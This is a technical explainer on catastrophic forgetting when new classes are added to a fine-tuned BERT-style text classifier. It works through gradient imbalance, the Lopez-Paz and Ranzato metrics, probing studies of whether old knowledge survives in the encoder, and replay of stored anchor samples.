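# Adding new classes to a fine-tuned language model: forgetting of the old classes and replay of anchor samples

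## What does it mean to add classes to a fine-tuned language model?

A text classifier assigns each text to one class from a fixed list, such as a news item to a topic or a customer's message to a type of request. A common way to build one is to take a pretrained language model, which has already had long training on unlabelled text, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the classes. In practice the list of classes grows, for example when a newspaper opens a new section or a bank launches a new kind of account. If the classifier's owners then fine-tune it on examples of the new classes alone, it often stops recognising the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix a few stored examples of the old classes, known as anchor samples, into the new round of training.

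AG News is a public collection of news items under four topics: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a classifier on World and Sports, with thousands of labelled items for each. Later it wants to add Business and Science, but an editor has had time to label only five items of each. World and Sports are the base classes, and Business and Science are the novel classes. Learning a class from K labelled examples is called K-shot learning, so this is a 5-shot problem, with ten new texts in all. The related term "few-shot" also has another meaning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) uses it for putting a few worked examples into the prompt of a generative model. That leaves the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning on the ten new texts changes them and so can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

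### From a text to a class probability

The pretrained part of the classifier is an encoder, a network that turns a text into numbers. Much of the work on this problem uses BERT, an encoder from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). They trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of them, and had the network predict the chosen tokens from the text on both sides. The smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million weights.

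Every input begins with a special classification token, CLS. After the last layer, the position of that token holds a vector $h$ of 768 numbers, the text's features, which the classifier uses as its summary of the whole text. Devlin and colleagues warn that $h$ is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. The arrangement of World and Sports items in this 768-dimensional space is therefore partly a product of the first round of fine-tuning, so a second round can disturb it.

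On top of the encoder sits the output layer. It holds one row of 768 weights for each class, the class vector $w_c$. To score a class, the model multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product $w_c \cdot h$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With $C$ classes, the probability of class $c$ for a text $x$ is

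$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(w_k \cdot h)}$$

which is the form that Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, give for BERT. If a match report scores 3 for Sports and 1 for World, softmax gives Sports a probability of 0.88 and World 0.12.

Training measures how wrong the model is with cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The loss for the match report is 0.13, but it would have been 2.13 if the correct label had been World. The training procedure calculates how each weight affects the average loss over a batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. In the standard recipe, this includes the encoder's 110 million weights as well as the 1,536 in a two-class output layer. Xiao and Zhu also describe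 a variant that needs less computation because it freezes the encoder and trains only the output layer.

### The second round of training

To add Business and Science, the publisher adds two rows to the output layer, usually filled with small random numbers. The layer now has 3,072 weights, and the sum in the formula has four terms instead of two. This changes the probabilities slightly even before training. If both new classes score 0 on the match report, the probability of Sports falls from 0.88 to 0.81, though Sports remains the most probable class.

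The result depends on the training data. Sequential fine-tuning uses only the ten new items and does nothing to protect what the model learned before. Joint training uses the thousands of World and Sports items together with the ten new ones, and is the usual upper reference for performance. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network that loses its first task under sequential training can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved. The loss therefore cannot be explained by a lack of capacity.

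Joint training requires keeping all the old data and training on it again. Van de Ven and colleagues note that practitioners still tend to retrain from scratch at intervals, on all the data they have. Joint training is a less reliable reference in a 5-shot problem than in a balanced one. With 10,000 base items and ten novel ones, the novel items make up about a thousandth of the training data. A model can reach a low average loss while doing badly on them, so another method could well beat joint training on the novel classes, Business and Science.

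Having only ten examples causes a further difficulty, unrelated to forgetting. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned in batches of 32, so the publisher's whole new dataset would not fill one batch. They also found that the larger version of BERT sometimes trained unstably on small datasets, even though these had thousands of examples, and they had to restart it several times and keep the best run. A result from one run on one choice of five examples per class is therefore not very reliable.

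### With or without a hint

The difficulty of the publisher's problem depends on what information the model receives when it is used. In task-incremental learning, each incoming item is marked with the training round its topic belongs to, so for an item from the second round the model only has to choose between Business and Science. In class-incremental learning, items have no such mark, and the model must choose among all four topics. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) ranks task-incremental learning as the easiest of its three scenarios and class-incremental learning as the hardest. Between them it places domain-incremental learning, in which the classes stay the same but the kind of input changes, as when a classifier of film reviews is given restaurant reviews.

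If the model is told which round an item belongs to, each round can have its own output layer or its own copy of the network, and van de Ven and colleagues observe that there is then no forgetting. The original BERT recipe effectively does this by producing a separate fine-tuned model for every task. Without that hint, the model must both identify the round and pick the right class within it. Identifying the round is often harder because it requires distinguishing classes that never appeared together in training. For example, a Business item about a football club's share price is easy to tell from Science but hard to tell from Sports, and sequential fine-tuning never trains the model on Business and Sports together.

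The publisher's readers will not label the rounds, so the class-incremental setting is the one that matters for adding classes, and good scores with the hint are weak evidence of how well a model will do in it. Papers use the names of these settings loosely. Tao and colleagues call their setting task-incremental, but it is class-incremental in the sense used here because their model has a single output layer that scores all 33 classes from five datasets and receives no hint.

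### Two measures, and what they miss

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined the measures that most later work reports. After each round of training, they test the model on every task and write the results in a grid, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after the model has learned task $i$. With $T$ tasks in all,

$$\text{final average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} \qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

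Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row. Backward transfer takes each earlier task's final score, subtracts the score the model had just after learning that task, and averages the differences. A large negative value means heavy forgetting. Here are invented figures for a classifier that learns three pairs of topics in turn:

| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
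| After task 1 | 95 | | |
| After task 2 | 70 | 90 | |
| After task 3 | 50 | 65 | 92 |

The final average is (50 + 65 + 92) / 3 = 69%. Backward transfer is ((50 − 95) + (65 − 90)) / 2 = −35 percentage points.

A second classifier might score 95% on task 1 and keep that accuracy, but reach only 56% on task 2 and 56% on task 3. Its final average is also 69%, and its backward transfer is zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise preferring the model with the higher backward transfer when the averages are close, which would favour this one, although it has barely learned anything new. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) also warns that a method that holds back the learning of new tasks can show high backward transfer and still end with low accuracy. For someone adding classes, it is safest to report the accuracy on base classes and on novel classes separately.

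Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments show why both measures are needed. They trained a small network on twenty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After training on the tasks in sequence, with one pass over each, the network had an average accuracy of 53% and a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, the figures were 43% and −40 points. Adding the losses back gives an average accuracy just after learning each task of roughly 61% with one pass and 83% with five, so with more passes the network learned each task better but then forgot far more of it. The same network trained on all the tasks shuffled together reached 83% after one pass and 89% after five.

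In the class-incremental setting, backward transfer also reflects the growing number of classes. The publisher's model is first scored on World and Sports when those are the only two options, and last scored when there are four. Some of the fall comes from the longer list and would also appear under joint training. Separating this part from forgetting requires a comparison with joint training on the same base-class test items. Backward transfer also assumes that accuracy on a task peaks right after the model learns it. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* notes that this can fail with replay, because a model that started poorly on a task may improve on it later from the stored examples.

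### Two losses under one name

Researchers use "forgetting" for two things in a fine-tuned language model. One is the loss of base classes, which is the subject here. For example, the publisher's model learns to recognise Sports in its first fine-tuning, but after the second it labels reports of matches as Business. The other is the loss of general knowledge from pretraining. Xiao and Zhu describe how fine-tuning BERT for one task can overfit it to that task and leave it less able to generalise to others. This could happen to the publisher's model in its first fine-tuning, before any new classes are added.

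Forgetting the base classes and losing general knowledge require different tests and different data. Testing on held-out World and Sports items measures the first loss, but not whether the encoder would still be a good starting point for another task, such as judging grammar. Stored World and Sports items are also the natural material for protecting the base classes, while protecting general knowledge requires broader data, such as a sample of pretraining text. The two losses can still occur together, since both come from changes to the same encoder weights.

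### Where the problem and the remedy come from

The problem is much older than BERT. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that the many small weight changes made for a new task do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, contrary to what Hinton and colleagues had supposed in 1986. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes their experiment, in which a small network learned the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one, until it got all of them right, and then trained on the 17 that involve a two. Its score on the old sums dropped to 20% within five rounds of the new ones, to 1% within ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that studied lists one item after another. Rehearsal, the direct ancestor of anchor replay, followed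 soon after. Robins's 1995 work covered both retraining on old items alongside new ones and a substitute called pseudorehearsal, which feeds the old network random inputs and rehearses its answers to them. The substitute works reasonably well on simple problems, according to van de Ven and colleagues, but harder ones need inputs that resemble the old data.

In early work, McRae and Hetherington reported that later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference if a network was first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain. This gave reason to hope that pretrained models would resist forgetting. BERT was pretrained on a vast amount of text, and language is full of regularities, yet Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which its accuracy on a first classification task fell almost to zero after it learned others.

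### The datasets that recur

Most of the classes in the experiments on language models come from six public datasets. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses all six and divides each group of classes into a stream of 5 to 15 tasks.

- AG News: news items under four topics.
- DBpedia: short encyclopedia descriptions in 14 categories, such as companies, films and plants.
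- CLINC150: brief requests to a digital assistant, with 150 intents (the things a user may want done).
- Banking77: customers' questions to a bank, with 77 intents that often differ only in detail.
- FewRel: sentences that mention two people, places or things, where the class is the relation between the two.
- TACRED: another collection of sentences for the same job, with relations such as a person's employer or place of birth.

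## Why does accuracy on the base classes fall?

The publisher's second round of training contains only Business and Science items, so World and Sports are never the correct answer. Under cross-entropy loss, every update then lowers the World and Sports scores on the new items. This does no harm on those items, which belong to neither class, but the same class vectors and encoder also score the old items, so the updates can lower the World and Sports scores on those too.

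### One update, followed through the output layer

Write $s_c = w_c \cdot h$ for the score of class $c$ and $p_c$ for its softmax probability. For a text whose correct class is $y$, the slope (gradient) of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each score against its slope, so the score of the correct class rises and every other score falls in proportion to the probability the model gave that class. Suppose the model gives the item about a football club's share price, whose correct class is Business, a probability of 0.7 for Sports and 0.1 for each of the other three topics. The slopes are then 0.7 for Sports, 0.1 for World and Science, and −0.9 for Business, so training pushes the Sports score down seven times as hard as the World score.

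If the training data included all four topics, training on the other topics' items would lower the Sports score, and training on Sports items would raise it again. Without Sports items, training only lowers it. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) calls this gradient imbalance and identifies it as the cause of the bias towards new classes. Business and Science items also lower each other's scores, but each of these topics has five items that raise its own score again.

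The slope on a score reaches the class vector multiplied by the text's features. One step with learning rate $\eta$ on a novel text with features $h_n$ and correct class $n$ therefore changes the class vectors like this:

$$w_n \leftarrow w_n + \eta\,(1-p_n)\,h_n \qquad\quad w_c \leftarrow w_c - \eta\,p_c\,h_n \quad (c \neq n)$$

A base text with features $h_b$ meets the altered vectors the next time the model scores it. Its scores change by

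$$\Delta s_n = \eta\,(1-p_n)\,(h_n \cdot h_b) \qquad\quad \Delta s_c = -\eta\,p_c\,(h_n \cdot h_b) \quad (c \neq n)$$

How a training step on the novel text affects the base text depends on the sign of $h_n \cdot h_b$. If it is positive, the step lowers the score of the base text's own class and raises that of the novel class. If it is negative, the step helps the base text.

*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives a real case of such spillover in the generative language model FLAN-T5. Training the model to correct its answer to a question about public relations lowered the scores of the words "not" and "duplicates" on that question by 3.4 and 3.8. This made no difference there because both words already had probabilities near zero. But part of the fall carried over to an older question, which asked whether two sentences about losing weight quickly were duplicates, and lowered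 the two scores by 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates", the right answer, had scored 0.07 higher than "not" and now scored 0.07 lower.

### A worked example with two features

Take one base class, one novel class and two features instead of 768. The base text has features $h_b = (1, 0.5)$ and the novel text has $h_n = (1, -0.5)$. Let $d$ be the base class vector minus the novel class vector, and start with $d = (2, 2)$. The base class's lead on any text is then $d \cdot h$:

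- On the base text it is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so the model is right by a margin of 3.
- On the novel text it is 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the model misreads the text by 1.

The base class leads by 1 on the novel text, so softmax gives it a probability of 0.73. One step with learning rate 1 subtracts 0.73 $h_n$ from the base class vector and adds the same amount to the novel one. This subtracts 1.46 $h_n$ from the difference $d$, which becomes (0.54, 2.73). The model now classifies the novel text correctly with a margin of 0.83, but the margin on the base text has dropped from 3 to 1.90.

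Each further step on the novel text subtracts another multiple of $h_n$ from $d$. Subtracting $h_n$ once adds $h_n \cdot h_n$ = 1.25 to the novel text's margin and takes $h_n \cdot h_b$ = 0.75 from the base text's, so the base margin falls by 0.6 for each point the novel margin gains. When the novel margin has risen 5 points, from −1 to 4, the base margin has fallen by 5 × 0.6 = 3, from 3 to 0, and the base text's prediction flips.

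The two texts share the first feature and differ in the second. The shared feature contributes 1 to the dot product, and the distinguishing feature contributes −0.25. Without the shared feature, the dot product would have been negative, and the same training step would have raised the base margin.

### Why most texts share a direction

The feature vectors of real language models have a large common part. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both vectors' lengths) between the vectors of randomly chosen words. The average would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. It was above zero in almost all layers of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older model), so the vectors occupy a narrow cone. The average was almost 1 in GPT-2's last layer. In BERT, it was lower in the last layer than in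 the one before it.

Those were vectors of single words, but Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, also found high cosine similarity between BERT's CLS vectors for the requests in CLINC150. When text vectors lie in a narrow cone, almost every pair has a positive dot product, so a training step on one Business item lowers the Sports score on almost every text, including match reports.

The measurement does not fit the publisher's model exactly, because Zheng and colleagues took it before any fine-tuning and ignored a small extra layer between BERT's CLS vector and the output layer. Zhou and Srikumar found in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) that fine-tuning moves texts with different labels further apart while largely keeping their original arrangement. Some base and novel items may therefore have small or negative dot products after the first round. *All Bark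 and No Bite* (2021) adds that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity, which makes the cone a poor description of the other dimensions. This matters less for forgetting, because the output layer uses the plain dot product, and a few large features common to all texts would have the same effect as the first feature in the worked example.

Image classifiers have the same weakness for a simpler reason. Their last step usually replaces negative features with zero, as *PCR* (2023) notes, so the dot product of two images' feature vectors cannot be negative. The survey *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) reports that old classes get significantly lower scores than new ones. Zheng and colleagues saw the same gap in language models and also found that the old class vectors had moved away from their original positions.

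To isolate the effect of the output layer, they also froze the encoder of Pythia-410m, a generative model, and trained only the output layer on the intents of CLINC150, ten at a time. Final accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.0% when they trained the encoder too. This version scored classes by cosine similarity instead of the dot product, but it shows that training the output layer alone can make accuracy collapse almost completely.

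The formula is also a loose guide to which base classes suffer most. It suggests that those resembling the novel classes should, since the model gives them the highest probability on novel texts. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, tested an earlier proposal to predict forgetting from the average score each old class receives on the new examples before training on them starts. In their image experiments, the prediction was moderately good for the second batch of classes, but for the third, on one dataset, the rank correlation was only 0.25. Measures taken from the output layer's gradients throughout training ranked the classes far better. However, their models also replayed old examples, and the strongest measure concerned how poorly those examples represented the full data, so the result is only partly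 about training on new classes alone.

### Changes in the encoder

The loss also has a slope with respect to the features themselves:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_c p_c\,w_c - w_y$$

Training moves the novel text's features towards its own class vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the class vectors. It can do this only by changing the encoder's weights, which also produce the features of every World and Sports item. In the worked example, the first step pulls the novel text's features in the direction (−1.46, −1.46). If the base text's features moved by a tenth of that vector, the base margin would shrink by about 0.6, even with the original class vectors.

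In the second round, the encoder gets better at separating Business from Science, but no training example penalises it for placing match reports among the Business items. *PCR* describes the same effect for images, where the network mainly learns features that distinguish the new classes, and samples of old and new classes end up close together.

Jin and Ren provide indirect evidence that this matters in language models. They corrected one error at a time and recorded which examples from 36 earlier tasks the model then forgot, meaning that it began to get them wrong. In theory, when only the output layer trains, the effect of training on one example on the model's output for another depends on the dot product of their features, so they used that product to predict which examples the model would forget. They scored the predictions with F1 (maximum 100), which combines the share of forgotten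 examples that they predicted with the share of predicted examples that the model did forget.

| F1 of the prediction | BART0, output layer only | BART0, whole model | FLAN-T5 (780M), output layer only | FLAN-T5 (780M), whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of features | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Flagging examples that are often forgotten | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |

The dot product does better than the simple baseline when only the output layer is trained, but much worse when the whole model is trained. Once training changes the encoder, the original features are poor predictors of which old examples the model will get wrong. The evidence for the output-layer formula is moderate, because on a larger FLAN-T5 with 3 billion weights, the dot product scored below the baseline even with the encoder frozen (59.0 against 63.6).

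The two kinds of damage can also happen at very different speeds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small generative models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal features continued to represent the missing and remaining rules as equivalent for orders of magnitude more steps before deteriorating. When a model pretrained on English and French was fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped producing French well before 100 steps, while its French features began to degrade only after about 100.

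Luo and colleagues attribute the slow damage to random variation between batches, which makes the weights drift randomly. Their results imply that halving the learning rate doubles the time until the outputs change and quadruples the time until the features change. Their experiment is an imperfect comparison with adding classes because they fine-tuned on a narrower version of the old data. When they introduced new rules instead, the models forgot and then relearned, a pattern the researchers left for later study.

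### How large is the fall?

de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, measured the fall for BERT with plenty of data. They fine-tuned it on five datasets in turn, making one pass over 115,000 examples from each. Besides AG News and DBpedia, they used Yahoo (questions sorted by topic) and the star ratings of Yelp and Amazon reviews. After the last dataset the model had an average accuracy of 18.4% over four different orders. Joint training reached 73.6%. The final accuracy on each dataset, in the order of training, was:

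| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | Yelp 1.1 | AG News 0.0 | DBpedia 0.0 | Amazon 4.3 | Yahoo 68.7 |
| ii | DBpedia 0.0 | Yahoo 0.0 | AG News 3.1 | Amazon 57.9 | Yelp 48.9 |
| iii | Yelp 0.0 | Yahoo 0.0 | Amazon 1.3 | DBpedia 11.4 | AG News 93.9 |
| iv | AG News 0.0 | Yelp 0.0 | Amazon 0.0 | Yahoo 14.1 | DBpedia 8.1 |

Scores on the first three datasets always end near zero, so the average is often little more than the last dataset's score divided by five. A growing list of classes cannot explain these low scores, because the output layer covered all 33 classes from the start and the jointly trained model chose among the same 33.

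Amazon in order ii is the exception, as the gradient account would predict. Yelp and Amazon share five rating classes, so the Yelp reviews that came afterwards kept supplying examples of them, and accuracy on Amazon stayed at 57.9%. The same paper's question-answering experiments also fit this account. In question answering, the model marks where an answer starts and ends in a passage, using the same output weights for every dataset, so no class goes without examples. Sequential training scored an F1 of 53.1 against 67.8 for joint training, a much smaller loss than in classification, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

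Forgetting explains only part of the 18.4%. In order iv, DBpedia came last, so no later training could have overwritten it, but the model scored only 8.1% on it just after training. BERT trained on DBpedia alone reached 30.5%, while the jointly trained model scored 95.9% on it, so the single pass over DBpedia evidently failed to train the model properly. DBpedia's low scores in the other orders are therefore weak evidence of forgetting. The zeros for AG News are stronger evidence, since BERT trained on AG News alone reached 93.8%.

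Replacing the 8.1% with 95.9% would raise the overall average to about 23%. The paper's summary also gives averages of 27.8% and 26.7% for orders ii and iii, but the individual scores average 22.0% and 21.3%, which would lower the overall average to 15.6%. With either change, sequential training ends roughly 50 points or more below joint training. Replay narrowed this gap in the same experiments.

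### Few examples, many epochs

The publisher's ten novel items fit in one batch, so an epoch (one pass over the data) is a single update. Training for many epochs is tempting because one update teaches the model very little. Continuing the worked example shows what the extra updates cost:

| Updates on the novel text | Probability of the novel class | Novel margin | Base margin |
|---|---|---|---|
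| 0 | 0.27 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 2.53 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 3.23 | 0.46 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 4.02 | −0.01 |

The model classifies the novel text correctly after one update. The other 21 updates only make it more confident, and they remove the rest of the base margin. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so updates keep changing the model until training is stopped.

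The damage in this table slows because the push shrinks as the novel probability approaches 1. In practice, this slowdown may be weaker. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned BERT with Adam, a training method that rescales every update. Luo and colleagues explain that an Adam update stays roughly the size of the learning rate however small the gradient becomes. If the gradient also keeps the same sign, as it can when the same ten texts return every epoch, the weights move steadily in one direction.

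Training on a large novel dataset also lowers accuracy on the base classes, as it did for BERT after a single pass. But each new Business item adds information about what Business items look like, whereas a fiftieth pass over the same five items adds almost none and can fit the model to incidental details such as a company's name. More passes also led to far more forgetting in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit experiments.

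Repetition harms some models much more than others. Jin and Ren fine-tuned whole models for 30 updates on a single example. BART0 lost 8.0% of its previously correct answers on earlier tasks, while FLAN-T5 lost less than 0.15%.

With so little data, it is hard to decide when to stop training. In *Incremental Few-shot Text Classification with Multi-round New Classes*, Xia, Yin and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark from Banking77 in which 20 base intents have 2,088 training examples, and each later round adds ten intents with 30 examples in total. They supply no development set, the held-out examples normally used to choose settings such as the number of epochs, because they expect real users to have no labelled examples to spare. The publisher can't rely on accuracy on the ten training items instead, because it can reach 100% long before accuracy on World and Sports begins to fall.

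## Is the old knowledge erased, or can the output layer no longer read it?

Suppose that after the second round the publisher's classifier labels match reports as Business. Changes to the encoder may have made the features of match reports similar to those of Business items. Or the features of match reports may still cluster together, well away from those of Business items, but the Sports class vector no longer points towards them. Accuracy on the old topics cannot distinguish these explanations, because it depends only on which class scored highest.

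In the worked example with two features, training changed only the class vectors. After 22 updates the model mislabeled the base text, but the text's features were still (1, 0.5). A new output layer with $d$ = (0, 4) would classify both texts correctly, each by a margin of 2. If real models forget in this way, a few stored examples might be enough to repair the output layer. If the encoder no longer separates the classes, training on the stored examples would also have to restore that separation, which is a much larger task.

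### How a probe works

The usual test gives the encoder a new output layer, called a probe, and measures how well it does:

1. Freeze the encoder after the last round of training.
2. Replace the output layer with a new linear layer that has random weights.
3. Train only the new layer, on labelled examples of the old and new classes.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out items.

*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) follows this procedure as standard practice, using the training data from every stage. The data should be mixed in step 3. Zheng and colleagues trained their probes for 20 epochs on a mixture of all tasks and report much lower accuracy without mixing, presumably because the probe then forgets earlier tasks as the original output layer did.

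One probe at the end of training is not enough, since its score may be lower than it would have been earlier. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) recounts that early work on continual learning found minimal forgetting in the features, and that later comparisons of probe accuracy before and after training on a task did find some. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a study of image classifiers, defines two measures for such comparisons. Shallow forgetting is the change in a task's accuracy that backward transfer averages over tasks. Deep forgetting is the same change in $R^{*}_{i,j}$, the accuracy on task $j$ of a probe trained after round $i$:

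$$ \text{deep forgetting} = R^{*}_{i,j} - R^{*}_{j,j}$$

If accuracy on World and Sports falls from 95% to 10% while probe accuracy falls from 96% to 93%, shallow forgetting is −85 points and deep forgetting is −3 points.

A high probe score is easy to overinterpret. The probe trains on labelled data for every old class, which sequential fine-tuning lacks, so its accuracy is what the classifier could reach if it were given all the old data again. The score may also come more from pretraining than from the first round of fine-tuning, so a fair test needs a second probe on an encoder that has not been fine-tuned. Kim and colleagues also point out that a probe cannot distinguish features that have not moved from features that have moved but remain separable.

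*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) adopts a similar caution from van de Ven and others, and adds a test that resets the classifier and measures how much performance recovers. A low probe score does not prove erasure either, because a linear probe can use only information that a weighted sum of the features can extract. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) therefore distinguishes information that is intact but misaligned from information that a linear readout can no longer extract.

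### BERT after five datasets

In BERT experiments by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, replaying 100 old examples at a time, which takes only four updates, restored much of the lost accuracy. This result led Tao and colleagues to suspect that the encoder had kept the information about the old classes, since four updates could hardly rebuild an encoder that had lost it.

They fine-tuned BERT on the same five datasets in the same four orders, without replay, then froze the encoder and trained one probe per dataset. Average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the order, against 78.9% for joint training. The table shows the results for order i, with the datasets listed in the order they were trained on. Its first row gives the trained output layer's scores from de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' own runs.

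| Accuracy (%) | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Amazon | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained output layer, after all five | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 68.7 |
| Probe, after all five | 56.4 | 92.0 | 99.1 | 56.8 | 75.2 |
| Probe on BERT without fine-tuning | 43.4 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 42.3 | 51.2 |
| BERT fine-tuned on that dataset alone | 62.8 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 62.4 | 75.1 |

A probe on BERT without any fine-tuning (third row) already classifies 80% of AG News correctly, so most of the 92% in the second row is not evidence of retention. The better measure is how much of the gain from fine-tuning remains. Fine-tuning on AG News alone adds 14.5 points, and 12 of them, or about 83%, remain after training on three more datasets. Nearly all of the gain remains on DBpedia, but only about 70% does on the two review datasets. The lowest figure for this model is 55%, for Yahoo in order ii, where three datasets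 followed it.

Yahoo shares some topics with AG News, so training on Yahoo might have refreshed the model's knowledge of AG News in order i. That can't be the main reason for the probe's high accuracy, because the probe still reached 91.5% in order ii, where only product and business reviews followed AG News.

Tao and colleagues repeated the test on ten other pretrained models, including GPT-2 and larger and smaller versions of BERT. They conclude that all of them do much better with fine-tuning than without it, whatever the order of the datasets, but their figures include exceptions among the smallest models. When DBpedia came first, the smallest version of BERT ended at 85.6%, compared with 85.7% without fine-tuning, and the next smallest ended at 93.7%, compared with 94.4%. In these two models, training on the later datasets removed everything that fine-tuning on DBpedia had added.

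The design also leaves out the hardest part of the publisher's problem, which is separating classes from different datasets. Each probe chose only among its own dataset's classes, which in effect gave it the text's source dataset. The results show that BERT still separates Sports from World, but not whether it separates Sports from a class in another dataset.

To examine this, they trained BERT on AG News and then on 30,000 Amazon reviews. News items that had been neighbours before the reviews tended to stay at similar angles to the centre of their class, with correlations of about 0.5 for one topic and 0.7 to 0.8 for the other three. But two-dimensional plots from the five-dataset run showed that, without replay, the features of old texts had moved into the region of the newest dataset. In their account, BERT loses few of the distinctions within a task (intra-task forgetting), and accuracy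 collapses because different tasks become mixed together (inter-task forgetting).

The plots are weak evidence that the classes mix, because reducing 768 dimensions to two can make groups overlap even when a linear layer could still separate them. Testing for mixing requires a single probe that has to choose among all the classes.

### One probe for all the classes

Zheng and colleagues built such a probe. They fine-tuned generative models on the 150 intents of CLINC150, in 15 tasks of ten intents each. The models' own accuracy fell from about 98% after the first task to about 10% after the last, but probe accuracy barely changed from the second task on. For Pythia-410m, probe accuracy was 91.05% before sequential fine-tuning and 91.08% afterwards.

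They conclude, correctly, that the models keep the knowledge needed for all 15 tasks, but the 91.05% comes from the pretrained model before it had seen any labelled intents. Its features could already separate the 150 intents, so fine-tuning had added almost nothing that later training could destroy. Even networks that started from random weights reached high probe accuracy on the intents after sequential fine-tuning. CLINC150 therefore shows that sequential fine-tuning does not ruin a good encoder, but it gives little evidence about whether the encoder keeps what it learned from fine-tuning.

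FewRel is a better test, because the pretrained features handle its 80 relations much less well. Probe accuracy there rose from 52.18% to 77.39% over eight tasks. The last task alone cannot explain this rise, because even an increase from 52% to 100% on that task would have raised the eight-task average by only 6 points.

However, the gain may not come from all eight tasks. When Zheng and colleagues froze the encoder after the first task (part of their method SEQ*), the probe reached 77.47%, practically the same as after training on all eight. Apparently the first task adapts the encoder to this kind of problem in general, and the seven later tasks have no net effect. Two methods that also replayed model-generated examples of old tasks reached about 81%, so plain sequential fine-tuning leaves the encoder somewhat worse than it could be.

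The same pattern appears in BERT when it labels each word of a text as part of a name, a date and so on. On the OntoNotes5 dataset, the probe's F1 rose from 52.9 to 71.9 with sequential fine-tuning, and to about 74 with methods that protect old classes. On a dataset of medical records, it rose from 58.2 to 73.4 with sequential fine-tuning, and to 76.4 with the best protective method. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap of two to three points to forgetting in the encoder, a small loss compared with the fall from 98% to 10%.

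The answer also depends on the kind of probe, because any probe shows only what it can extract from the encoder. A probe that assigns each text to the nearest class average, instead of training new weights, did significantly worse than a linear layer.

### How far the class vectors move

If the features remain usable, the problem must be in how the class vectors match them. A class's score is the dot product of its class vector and the text's feature vector, so it depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them. Longer vectors for the newest classes would raise their scores on every text whose feature vector is less than 90 degrees from theirs. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested this bias.

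Zheng and colleagues ruled this out by measuring the lengths of the vectors. In Pythia-410m, the newest class vectors were no longer than the old ones, and in BERT-large they were slightly shorter. The feature vectors were also fairly similar in length, which left the angles as the remaining explanation.

To follow the angles, they averaged the features of each class to get its centre. Just after task $t$, they computed the cosine similarity between each of that task's $N$ class vectors and the centres of all $M$ classes. They did the same again $k$ tasks later. The moving distance is the average change:

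$$\text{moving distance} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|C_{t+k}[m,n]-C_{t}[m,n]\right|$$

Here $C_t[m,n]$ is the similarity between centre $m$ and class vector $n$. For one task in CLINC150, the average covers 150 × 10 = 1,500 pairs. Suppose the Sports vector has a similarity of 0.6 with the Sports centre and 0.1 with the Business centre. If these become 0.2 and 0.3, the changes are 0.4 and 0.2, and the moving distance is their average, 0.3.

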